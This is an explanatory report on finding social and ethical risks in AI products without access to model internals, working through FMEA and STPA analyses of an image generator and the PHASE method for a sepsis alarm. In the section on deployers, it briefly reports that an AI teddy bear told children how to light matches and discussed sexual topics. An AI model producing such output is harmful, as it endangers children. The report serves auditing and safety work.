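# Finding Social and Ethical Risks in AI Products Without Access to the Model's Internals

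## What can be examined when a model is closed

Hospitals, employers, welfare offices and toymakers now use AI products in their work, and someone has to judge whether those products treat people safely and fairly. That may be a regulator, an outside auditor, the hospital that buys the product, or an employee whose job is to catch harm before release. Few of them can look inside the model, the trained mathematical part of the product that turns an input into an output. Its internals are its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input.

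Evaluators who can't see inside a model can still gather process evidence: interviews with staff, design documents, records of who decided what, logs, and operational data on what happened once people used the product. Researchers disagree about how much of the social and ethical risk (discrimination, loss of privacy, dangerous advice to a child) this evidence can reveal. The answer depends partly on why the model is closed.

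### Two senses of "hidden"

An owner may withhold a model's internals to protect trade secrets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that AI companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and model architectures as competition grows. Security is another reason, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Often the reason is the contract, which gives a firm that rents a model over the internet only the model's answers.

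A model's internals can also be public and still explain very little. Some models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, are at least partly public, so outsiders can run and test them. But a rejected loan applicant cannot learn from a list of weights why the model rejected her. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in classification and ranking, attributes this kind of obscurity to the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. It distinguishes this from corporate or state secrecy and from the reader's technical illiteracy, which an expert can remedy.

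A law, a court order or a better contract can end secrecy about a model, but none of them makes its weights intelligible. Secrecy is also worse for evidence about how a product was developed, because an owner who withholds the weights can withhold the meeting notes too, whereas the paperwork for a model that nobody can interpret may be perfectly readable. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies generally treat problems in their internal processes as confidential, so these problems seldom reach the published literature. Readable paperwork also matters inside companies. According to the same paper, many practitioners who manage a product's ethical risks have minimal understanding of the underlying model, partly because it is complex and partly because the teams that built it document and communicate poorly.

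### Model, system and product

For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found the boundary between model and system ambiguous throughout. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system adds an interface to the world and any other components the developer has connected.

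They count a component as part of the model if it is made of trained parameters. This includes the weights and any adapter, which is a small set of extra trained parameters attached to a finished model. It excludes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of every conversation, and any database from which the product fetches documents. A filter counts if it is a trained classifier, such as one that has learned to recognise indecent pictures, but not if it is just a list of banned words.

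A wider sense of "system" is more useful for studying harm. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) counts human agents and institutions among a system's parts. An AI system in this sense is the model together with its data, filters, interface, users and the people who run it. The product is what a vendor sells, usually a combination of model, filters and instructions. Vendors' use of the labels "model" and "system" doesn't reliably show what is included. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, whereas Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering.

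The boundary between a model and the app built on it can determine who is prosecuted. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The app ran on another company's language model, and the defendants argued that this model was inherently capable of producing explicit text. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at how the developers had changed the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. All of that evidence lay outside the model. It did not rule out that the model contributed, but the court was asking why explicit content kept appearing at scale in this app, and the prompts and settings were the relevant evidence for that question.

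### Who can see what

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. The table shows who usually has each kind, based on Vadlamani and colleagues' list of auditors.

| Access | What the examiner can do or see | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study the outputs | Outside researchers, civil society groups, users |
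| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each choice of word | Third-party auditors, some regulators |
| White-box | Read weights and activations, and train the model further | The company's own teams, some regulators |
| Outside-the-box | Read source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results | The company's own teams; auditors and regulators in part |

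Outside-the-box access, in the last row, is not a separate category for Vadlamani and colleagues, who place the documents and logs that auditors and regulators read under grey-box access or above. The distinction is worth keeping because an auditor can read every internal memo without any access to the model, or have the weights but know nothing about how the company tested them. White-box access typically excludes even the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

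The list omits deployers, the organisations that use a vendor's product on or for other people. A hospital or a city usually has only black-box access to the model it has bought. But it owns records, which the vendor may never see, of what its staff did with each output and what happened afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum an auditor should have, which is compatible with that view.

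### Safety belongs to the whole system

The case for looking beyond the model comes largely from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around aircraft and other machinery in which software and people share control. Dobbe draws seven lessons for AI from *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson, the field's best-known theorist. The most relevant here is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part is reliable if it always does what its specification requires, but safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how parts, people and institutions interact.

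In Leveson's terms, a loss is harm to something a stakeholder values, such as life, privacy or fair treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss when it coincides with the worst conditions in the system's surroundings. The definition limits hazards to states of the system because designers can often prevent those states but rarely control the surroundings.

Dobbe uses predictive policing as an example of harm without a broken part. Engineers adjust a model until its crime forecasts satisfy a statistical test of fairness. Officers then use the forecasts with their usual discretion and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Engineers include those arrest records in the data they use to train or test the next version, and the bias returns. Anyone who inspected only the model would see that it had passed its test. The policing did fail, but that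 is little reason to inspect the model more closely.

Writers in this field call such a system "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the word to a British coal mine after the Second World War, where new machinery should have raised output per worker but did not. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners, who had worked in small, stable teams, each paid by the weight it dug, until the new machines broke up those teams. The machinery worked, and the researchers concluded that they had to treat machines and social structure as one unit to explain why output had not risen.

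Making each part of a system safer does not necessarily make people safer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares this to Hurricane Katrina. The United States spent $14.5 billion on a flood control system after the storm, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay also presents the opposing view, held by supporters of governing the model itself, that measures at training and release can reduce the risks of many later uses, especially misuse. Advocates of system safety accept such measures as one approach among several, but question whether they are enough.

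### Four places where hazards arise outside the model

Products often contain several models. An image generator may have a classifier that screens the user's request, a model that draws the picture, and a second classifier that screens the result. If both classifiers follow one group's norms about what is indecent, the product will work less well for people from another group, even though the model that draws the picture has not changed. Rismani and colleagues identified this possibility in a 2023 study that applied two hazard analysis methods from safety engineering to image generators.

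The same study found a hazard between development teams. In the arrangement the researchers analysed, a responsible-AI team decides what the filters must catch and a product team builds the model. If the requirements arrive too late, the product team cannot put the necessary filters in place. Tests of the finished model might reveal the bad output but not the delay behind it. Both examples are problems the analysts anticipated could occur in a plausible product, not recorded cases of harm.

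Harm can arise from how a product and its user interact. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its "Autopilot" feature on drove into a tractor trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automation "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". It also found that the design allowed drivers to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the feature in ways the manufacturer had warned against. A better vision system might have saved Brown, but the car did roughly what it was designed to do, and the design let drivers rely on it for more.

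Kumma, a talking teddy bear, illustrates the gap between vendor and deployer. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold the toy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review after reports that the bear had explained how to light matches and discussed sexual topics, according to OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). Researchers at the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, had found this by talking to the toy, in some conversations for up to an hour. OpenAI suspended FoloToy as a customer and told Fox Business, for *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that its rules for protecting minors apply to every developer who builds on its models. The testers needed only black-box access to show that a toy on sale broke those rules,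 but conversation alone cannot establish whether the main fault lay in the model, in FoloToy's instructions to it or in a missing filter.

### What existing evaluations measure

Researchers mostly do not measure hazards in all the places where they arise. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers that proposed ways to assess whether an AI system follows an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy, and recorded which part of the system each measure examines. A measure can examine more than one part, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

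| Part examined | Measures | Share of 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 128 | 16.2% |

A quarter of the measures examine interaction, but 81 of those 201 concern trust, for instance users' own ratings of how far they trust a system. Fairness measures are by far the largest group, and 87.5% of them examine the model or its output. Very few measures cover the full system, and most of those concern sustainability, such as total energy use.

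The reviewers found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. One measure in the collection, the HONEST score, gives the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. The score indicates a hazard, but it does not measure what happened to people who read the completions.

The review's main search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023, so it misses much of the work on today's chatbots and agents. Because it looked for measures in the computing literature, it also leaves out most of the interviewing, document review and incident investigation that safety engineers and auditors do. It shows where computing researchers have looked, but it cannot show that looking elsewhere would find more. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that conventional evaluations capture immediate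 outputs and miss the longer-term consequences of use, but it also identifies a gap without proving that any particular method fills it.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who recommend process evidence may be making quite different claims. The mildest is that it supplements inspection of the model. Chen and Metcalf hold this view, describing sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis. Few people, if any, dispute this claim, but how much process evidence adds and what resources it requires remain open questions.

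A bolder claim is that investigators can use process evidence to find some risks without inspecting the model. Rismani and colleagues offered support for this in 2023 by listing more than 50 potential hazards and failures of image generators without details of the model involved. However, listing potential hazards takes fairly little effort. Better support would be a case in which investigators traced an actual harm to its source using only documents, interviews or logs.

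The strongest claim is that process evidence can replace inspection of the model's internals. A list of discovered risks cannot prove this, however long it is, because it does not show which risks were missed. Somebody would have to examine the same product both ways and find that inspecting the internals revealed nothing important beyond the process evidence. One serious fault visible only in the weights would disprove the claim for that product, and perhaps for others like it.

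## An image generator for artists: two hazard analyses worked through

A text-to-image generator creates a picture from a written description, or prompt. Rismani and colleagues, a group from McGill University and Google Research, chose one for their 2023 study because such models are opaque and complex, yet practitioners were considering them for many uses. They applied Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a plausible product, a public demo for professional artists, without details of the model inside it. They left both methods unchanged because they wanted to know whether techniques used for aircraft and power stations would also reveal social and ethical risks.

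### What the analysts had to work with

Engineers who carry out FMEA or STPA normally work for the company that makes the product and know it well. Rismani and colleagues had to collect that knowledge first. They ran 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries, including filmmakers, curators and digital artists, who had all used image generators in their work. They showed the artists a list of harms that algorithms can cause and asked which fitted their experience. They also spent an hour with each of eight people who had developed or evaluated image generators or managed their release, and told them not to share anything confidential. They filled some of the gaps with published material, notably the data card (a public description of a training dataset) for Google's image generator Parti.

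Both methods begin with a map, and the analyst decides what goes on it. The researchers drew three maps, which they call scopes. The data processing scope runs from identifying the source data to having a dataset ready for training. The product integration scope covers how the image model works with the filters around it. The use scope covers a filmmaker who generates storyboard pictures for a client's video. The researchers picked these three because they had the most public and shareable information about them.

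The lead author carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each scope, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, for a total of roughly 60 to 72 hours, not including the workshops and interviews.

### FMEA: how each step can fail

FMEA breaks a process into steps and asks how each could go wrong. Carmakers have used it since the late 1960s, according to SAE International, which publishes engineering standards. The analyst does the following:

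1. List every step of the process, or every function of a component.
2. For each one, write down the failure modes, meaning the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, from 1 (hardly ever) to 10 (almost always).
5. List the controls that might catch the failure and score detection from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the team will almost certainly notice the failure, and 10 means that it almost certainly won't.
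6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, or RPN, and deal with the highest numbers first.

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000. Published scales attach a word or phrase to each score. In *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies FMEA to the fairness of exams, a severity of 5 means "moderate", 8 means "extreme" and 10 means "hazardous".

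For the data-processing scope, the researchers took their list of steps from the Parti data card. Six filters remove records with sensitive data, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, images that do not match their captions, and text that is mostly numbers. The researchers considered whether each filter could stop working altogether, remove too little, remove too much, or behave in an unintended way. They listed 22 possible failures, six of each of the first three kinds and four of unintended behaviour.

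One possible unintended behaviour is that the language filter deletes English words that are new or used only by particular social groups. The study gives no scores for this failure, so the scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Score | Invented value | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 | Artists who use these words get poor pictures, but nobody comes to physical harm |
| Occurrence | 8 | People coin new words all the time |
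| Detection | 9 | Nobody looks at the captions that the filter deletes |

The RPN is 6 × 8 × 9 = 432, and the detection score of 9 is the largest factor. If someone at the company read a sample of the deleted captions each month, the detection score might fall to 3 and the RPN to 144, although the filter would be no better.

### Why the ranking can mislead

The three scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet it counts as twice as bad when the scores are multiplied.

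Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe the problems this causes in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8 has an RPN of 192, the same as a far more serious but rarer failure with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 8. If the analyst raises both severity scores by one point, the RPN of the milder failure rises by 64, to 256, while that of the more serious one rises by only 24, to 216. The scale also has large gaps. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products, and the highest below 1,000 is 900.

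The real scores that Rismani and colleagues gave to the sensitive-data filter show what this does to a list of priorities.

| What the sensitive-data filter does | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes too little | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Removes too much | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
| Removes nothing | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |

(The severity of 9 in the top row follows from the other numbers, since 315 ÷ 35 = 9.)

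The most severe failure, forgetting to filter the data at all, ranks last. It has the same detection score as a filter that removes too much, so although a team will probably notice the omission, which may justify a low rank, that can't explain why it ranks below the other failure. Their order depends on severity times occurrence, which is 10 × 4 for the missing filter and 8 × 7 for the excessive one. Even if the occurrence scores are exact, the order would reverse if harm at level 10 were more than 1.75 times as bad as harm at level 8. Here, level 10 is a generator that may reproduce people's sensitive data, and level 8 is a training dataset that is too small. Many people would put the ratio well above 1.75, but they can't express that on this scale.

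The scores also depend on who assigns them. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British cancer centre separately scored 34 ways lung radiotherapy could go wrong. For half of these, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest RPN from a single rater was 320, but the highest group average was 207. The image-generator study had one lead analyst, so it doesn't show how much a second analyst would have disagreed.

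Much of the car industry has moved away from the RPN. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from VDA QMC, the German carmakers' quality centre, describes a joint German and American handbook that replaces the RPN with "action priority", a rating of high, medium or low that the analyst reads from a table. SAE International (2021) added the same method to its own standard, having played down RPN thresholds in an earlier one. Rismani and colleagues cite a 2019 report on the joint handbook as the source of their scales but still ranked by RPN. Hospitals also rank by RPN, for example in *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen*, which covers tissue samples sent to pathologists during surgery.

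A bad ranking does not remove anything from the list, so the flaw does not affect what the study found. But it would matter to a company with time to fix only the top few items.

### STPA: how a safe-looking instruction becomes unsafe

STPA starts from the idea that accidents can happen when no part has failed. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Every car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which were stuck on the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. Each device had worked as its designers intended, so a list of ways it could break would not have included this problem.

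The analysis has four steps. In the first, the analyst finds out what stakeholders value and restates each value as a loss. Rismani and colleagues derived six losses from what the artists and developers told them: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analyst then looks for hazards that could lead to those losses, and Rismani and colleagues identified three for data processing.

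| Hazard: the training dataset... | Losses it could lead to |
|---|---|
| contains low-quality pairs of text and image | creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| contains harmful content | accessibility, quality, reputation |
| is not diverse in what it represents | diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation |

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the dataset must not contain harmful content". Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to avoid vague words such as "unsafe" in a hazard, and "harmful" is also vague because it doesn't specify who is harmed. The list of losses is also narrow. It omits loss of privacy, so if a person's medical photograph ended up in the dataset, the analysis would treat it only as a threat to accessibility, quality and somebody's reputation.

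The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, called the control structure. Each controller (a person, a team or a piece of software) sends instructions, called control actions, down to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. The responsible-AI team is at the top of the researchers' diagram and tells the product team what the filters must remove and what properties the dataset should have. The product team designs the filters and chooses their thresholds (how suspicious a record must look before the filter deletes it). Software at the bottom does the filtering. An arrow on the diagram means only that the instruction can be sent, and the recipient may not follow it.

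The researchers analysed four of the diagram's six control actions, leaving out the two that concern collecting source data. They knew from their interviews that lawyers also set privacy and copyright requirements for training data, but they did not include lawyers as a controller. Late or mistaken legal advice would therefore be hard to find using the diagram.

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes should come on during landing, but braking during take-off could run the aircraft off the runway. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe, and say that there are no others. The table applies them to one action, setting requirements for data filtering. Only the third example comes from the study, and the others are illustrations.

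| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The responsible-AI team never asks for a filter on sensitive data |
| Given | The team asks for a filter so broad that it removes slang along with abuse |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The requirements arrive too late for the product team to build the filters |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | An old list of banned terms stays in force after the words have changed their meaning |

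Four control actions and four kinds of error give 16 combinations. Some combinations yield no unsafe control actions and others yield several, and the researchers ended up with 22 in total. Bigger diagrams can make the analysis unmanageable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists exponential growth in the number of items as a drawback of the method.

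An unsafe control action is by definition one that leads to a hazard, so the fact that all 22 led to at least one is little evidence that STPA picks up connections between hazards, though Rismani and colleagues take it as a sign of this. The more informative result is that some of the actions, including the late requirements, led to all three hazards. A late requirement can leave the dataset poor in quality, harmful and unrepresentative at once, which is a reason not to give social risks and performance problems to separate teams.

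The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Suppose the product team moves its training date three weeks earlier without telling the responsible-AI team, which keeps working to the old date and sends its requirements after the filtering has finished. The cause is missing feedback, and the remedy might be a rule that filtering cannot start until both teams have signed off on the requirements. Leveson and Thomas also ask for scenarios in which the controller gives the right instruction at the right time but it has no effect, for example because the product team files the requirements and never builds the filter.

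The study describes few scenarios of its own. One comes from the integration scope, where the product team tunes the image model without seeing the results of the filter that screens finished pictures. The team could then set the wrong limits on the model without ever finding out.

### What the two methods turned up

| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 |
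| Product integration | 14 | 16 |
| Use | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The paper's summary gives the total as "50+ potential hazards and failures" but does not show how it was calculated. Adding the two columns gives 94, but some problems appear in both. Adding the 47 failure modes to the nine hazards, three in each scope, gives 56, which may be the total the researchers meant.

Readers can check only some of these entries. The paper prints scores for only six of the 47 failure modes. Its appendix prints the list of unsafe control actions for product integration twice, once under the data processing heading. That list has eight entries, but the main text reports 16.

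Of the 22 failure modes in data processing, the researchers judged that 12 had clear social or ethical implications and 10 concerned performance problems such as blurry pictures. They give examples but no such count for the other two scopes. A prompt filter that works for English may miss Arabic written in Latin letters. The generator may be unable to draw ideas from an artist's own culture, a failure the researchers had not seen anyone discuss. Other entries have little to do with AI. Three of the nine unsafe control actions in the use scope concern the client, who might brief the filmmaker too late, too vaguely or too restrictively, which could also happen if the filmmaker drew by hand.

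Rismani and colleagues give most attention to two findings from data processing. The first concerns the language filter, software that developers use to remove captions that aren't in English. If the filter doesn't recognise a new word, it deletes the captions containing it, along with their pictures. The model then has less chance to learn how to depict the word, and an artist who types it gets a poor result. New words often come from historically marginalised groups, so the artists most affected are likely to belong to those groups. The researchers reached this finding with both methods.

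Nobody in the study tested whether any real filter behaves this way. Someone inside the company could do so fairly easily by running the filter on captions that contain recent slang and counting how many it keeps. They would need access to the filter but not the model. An outsider could type the slang into the finished product, but a bad picture would not show that the filter was the cause, because the word might be newer than the dataset or too rare in it.

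The other finding is that the responsible-AI team may send its filtering requirements too late. The researchers found this with STPA and not with FMEA because the FMEA map contained only six filters, while the STPA map also included the teams and an arrow for the requirements. One of the four standard STPA questions about any arrow is whether the instruction could come too late.

FMEA did come close. The researchers wrote that a sensitive-data filter might remove nothing because nobody had required the filtering. An analyst who had listed "responsible-AI team sends requirements" as a step would very likely have recorded "sends them late" as a failure mode. FMEA can handle steps that people carry out, and hospitals use it to study how doctors prescribe drugs and nurses give them. So the finding results partly from where the researchers drew the boundary of each map, although STPA makes it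 harder to leave the teams out.

Direct comparisons of the methods are similarly mixed. Leveson, who developed STPA, and Thomas maintain that in every evaluation it found everything the older methods found and much more, at a much lower cost. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Using STPA, the students found an average of 44% of all the safety requirements anyone in the experiment reported, compared with 33% using FMEA. STPA also took them longer, 116 minutes compared with 94. The percentages don't account for requirements that every student missed.

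Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that brakes a car before a collision. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, of which 13 were the same. Eight appeared only under FMEA, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything FMEA does. None of those eight involved an interaction between components. This fits the image-generator study, where the extra finding from STPA concerned an interaction between two teams. A company that can use only one method could choose FMEA if it worries more about its filters, or STPA if it worries more about handovers between its staff.

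### How far to trust the lists

No one has a complete list of what can go wrong with an image generator, so Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with published research and news reports. Some findings matched. For example, other researchers had already shown that filters for adult content let a good deal of it through. Such matches show that the methods can lead an analyst to real problems, though these analysts knew the field well and may already have had the problems in mind. The comparison can't show whether the findings that had no match are real problems.

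Incident records make a better test. Shebl and colleagues used them to check the work of two hospital teams that had carried out FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Of the 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the records. The teams were experienced professionals analysing their own daily work, yet they overlooked a failure as simple as a patient not getting the drug. Incident records are also incomplete, because they contain only what someone noticed and reported, so the true share of missed failures could be higher or lower.

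A trial at Google provides some evidence in STPA's favour. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which adapts the method to advanced AI, describes how two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of Google's services and identified defects. Had they done the analysis at the outset, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, but the incidents were real. The engineers also had months to analyse a system that their own employer ran, whereas each analysis in the image-generator study took about a day and a half of working time and relied partly on assumptions about the product.

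Those assumptions matter because a risk that is not on the map cannot appear in the results. Many artists object that developers train image generators on their work, and the researchers mention this complaint in their paper's background section, but none of their three scopes could have produced it. Data processing began after the source data had been obtained, and the researchers invited only artists who had worked with the tools, which left out anyone who refused to use them. Loss of livelihood is also not among the six losses. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's choice of scope, background, and incentives. They also note that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering and that the artists and developers supplied information but took no part in the analysis.

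The other large gap is the model itself. The researchers left out its architecture because they found it hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure, so their diagrams show the model as a single box. They could list demeaning stereotypes as a possible output, but they could not establish whether any particular model produces them, which would require testing it, or which part of its training was responsible.

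The researchers lacked details about the model, but several of them worked at Google Research, where the lead author was a part-time intern, and they could question people who had built image generators. A journalist or regulator with only the Parti data card could repeat much of the FMEA, because the card lists all six filters. The STPA would be harder to repeat, since the researchers learned from interviews which teams take part in data processing and what each contributes. An outsider could guess that requirements sometimes arrive late, as they do in most large organisations. To check whether this happened with a particular product, they would need to know when one team sent the requirements and when the other finished its filters, and only the company has those dates.

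## A sepsis alarm and an insulin pump: tracing a harm to a decision

The analyses of the image generator listed what might go wrong. A hospital or regulator often has the opposite task of finding out which decision led to a harm that a patient has already suffered. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue that STPA can help with both tasks. They adapted it to AI as Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE) and tried it on three products: the same image generator, a Dutch alarm for sepsis in premature babies, and a Canadian insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm. The two medical products were still research projects, so their harms are hypothetical.

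### The sepsis alarm

Late-onset sepsis is a life-threatening illness that newborns can develop after their first week, from bacteria in their surroundings. It is hard to diagnose early because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it only once it has advanced. Doctors therefore tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these have side effects. A Dutch hospital team is developing a model that estimates an infant's risk before any doctor suspects the illness. At the time of the analysis, the model ran in "shadow mode", making predictions that doctors did not act on.

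The model is a linear regression. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone with the weights could see which measurements raise an infant's score. Rismani and colleagues worked without the weights, using a published article about the project and conversations with two people who had helped build the model. They found 33 unsafe control actions: nine in collecting and processing the data, 12 in building and testing the model, and 12 in using it on the ward.

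### Following a misdiagnosis back to its source

Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses an infant after an alarm. An auditor tests the alarm's model in isolation and reports that its accuracy is acceptable. The PHASE paper points out that the harm can still come from the combination of an imperfect alarm and a doctor who trusts it too much or misreads it.

In an invented example, a sepsis alarm is right for 90% of infants with sepsis and 90% of those without, and 50 of every 1,000 infants develop sepsis. The alarm goes off for 45 of the 50 infants with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are correct. A doctor who takes "90% accurate" to mean that an infant with an alarm is 90% likely to have sepsis will give antibiotics to many who don't need them. A doctor who assumes that infants without an alarm don't have sepsis may miss the five cases the alarm didn't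 detect.

Real systems can do worse. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, applied STPA to the scores that more than half of US states use to flag patients who might misuse prescription drugs. They cite research on models built from similar data, in which only 11% of patients scoring in the top 1% were true positives.

To trace the misdiagnosis, an investigator starts from the doctor's decision and works back through the diagram of who controls what. Rismani and colleagues describe three places where control could have failed but do not specify what evidence would distinguish them, so the last column of the table lists some suggested evidence.

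| Where control failed | What went wrong | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The training data lacked a condition that occurs on this ward, and the data team and model team did not compare notes | Training records set against the ward's own patients |
| Model | Training left the model with a poor rule for turning measurements into a risk | Tests on new cases, or the weights |
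| Use | The doctor did not understand what the alarm meant | Interviews, and logs of what the doctor did after each alarm |

Only the second of these requires access to the model, and black-box access might be enough. The diagram gives the investigator a list of places to look and people to ask, but it doesn't show which of the three happened.

A harm can also have more than one cause. Suppose the training data contained no infants on a certain type of ventilator, so the alarm often goes off for them without reason, and nobody told the doctors about this gap. The data team could have prevented the harm by filling the gap, as could whoever trained the doctors by telling them about it, since they would then have discounted the alarm. Investigators who stopped at the first fault they found would miss the other.

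One hazard on the analysts' list could help a bad model pass its audit. Hospital records contain traces of doctors' suspicions, such as an order for a blood test. A model that learns from those traces will look accurate on old records, but it is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, when the traces don't exist yet. An auditor could discover this problem by asking how the team chose the model's variables.

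Google engineers have applied this kind of reasoning to real failures, though in software services rather than patient care. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a program that received bad information from another program and therefore scheduled an unsafe action for 30 days later. There were warning signs, but no engineer was monitoring them, and the action went ahead and caused an outage. Here too there were two faults, one between the programs and one between the software and the staff.

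### When the alarm becomes compulsory

Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of how the same alarm software could be used on the ward. In the first, doctors may ignore the alarm, so the doctor is at the top and the alarm only supplies information. In the second, the hospital requires doctors to use the alarm, so it moves above the doctor because it now limits what the doctor can decide.

The move adds a control action, the alarm, which can cause harm in new ways. It can fail to sound, sound falsely or sound late. It can also sound so often that staff stop paying attention and ignore a genuine warning. Ordinary STPA can represent either arrangement, but under PHASE, analysts should expect AI components to switch between controlling and being controlled, and should draw a diagram for each role.

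Whether the alarm is optional or compulsory affects who is responsible for a harm. An investigator would ask why the doctor relied on an optional alarm, but would do better to ask why the hospital imposed a compulsory one and what evidence the managers had. The analysts list hospital management among the stakeholders but include it in neither diagram. They also left out nurses and parents, to keep the analysis simple. Anyone who traced a harm to the software through the second diagram would have to work out for themselves that a manager had imposed it.

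### What else PHASE changes

Besides switching roles, PHASE makes three changes to standard STPA. First, analysts count poor performance and social harms, such as loss of privacy or justice, as losses alongside death, injury and damage. The guideline suggests listing four to six losses and never more than ten.

The sepsis case shows that a broader definition does not guarantee a complete list. Its list of losses covers life or injury, time, reputation, privacy and quality, but not fair treatment. Later, the researchers describe a model that treats some groups of patients unfairly and label the resulting loss "equity", but give it the number they had already used for quality. This may be only a slip, but a team deciding what to fix can easily overlook unfairness if it isn't listed as a separate loss. One strength of the method is that the list is explicit, so a reader can spot the omission.

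PHASE also draws the boundaries of the analysis around processes, such as preparing data or using the product, rather than the model. It does this because STPA analyzes control, and developers have much less control over what a model learns than over its data and design. Because the analysis focuses on processes, it needs little information about the model's internals.

PHASE's remaining change to STPA addresses products whose abilities shift after the analysis. If developers retrain a model, or a hospital starts using it on full-term babies, the safeguards may no longer fit. Analysts using STPA are already supposed to repeat the work over a product's life, so PHASE mainly adds a reminder of what to look for, and it cannot predict what a retrained model will do.

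Rismani and colleagues sort the unsafe control actions they found into three kinds:

- **Malfunction.** The insulin pump does not release the required dose, or the sepsis alarm gives a false warning.
- **Poor design or misuse.** The team that prepares the sepsis data picks the wrong clinical measurements for the model to learn from.
- **Failed coordination.** Developers receive incomplete safety requirements, or have no time to act on them before the launch.

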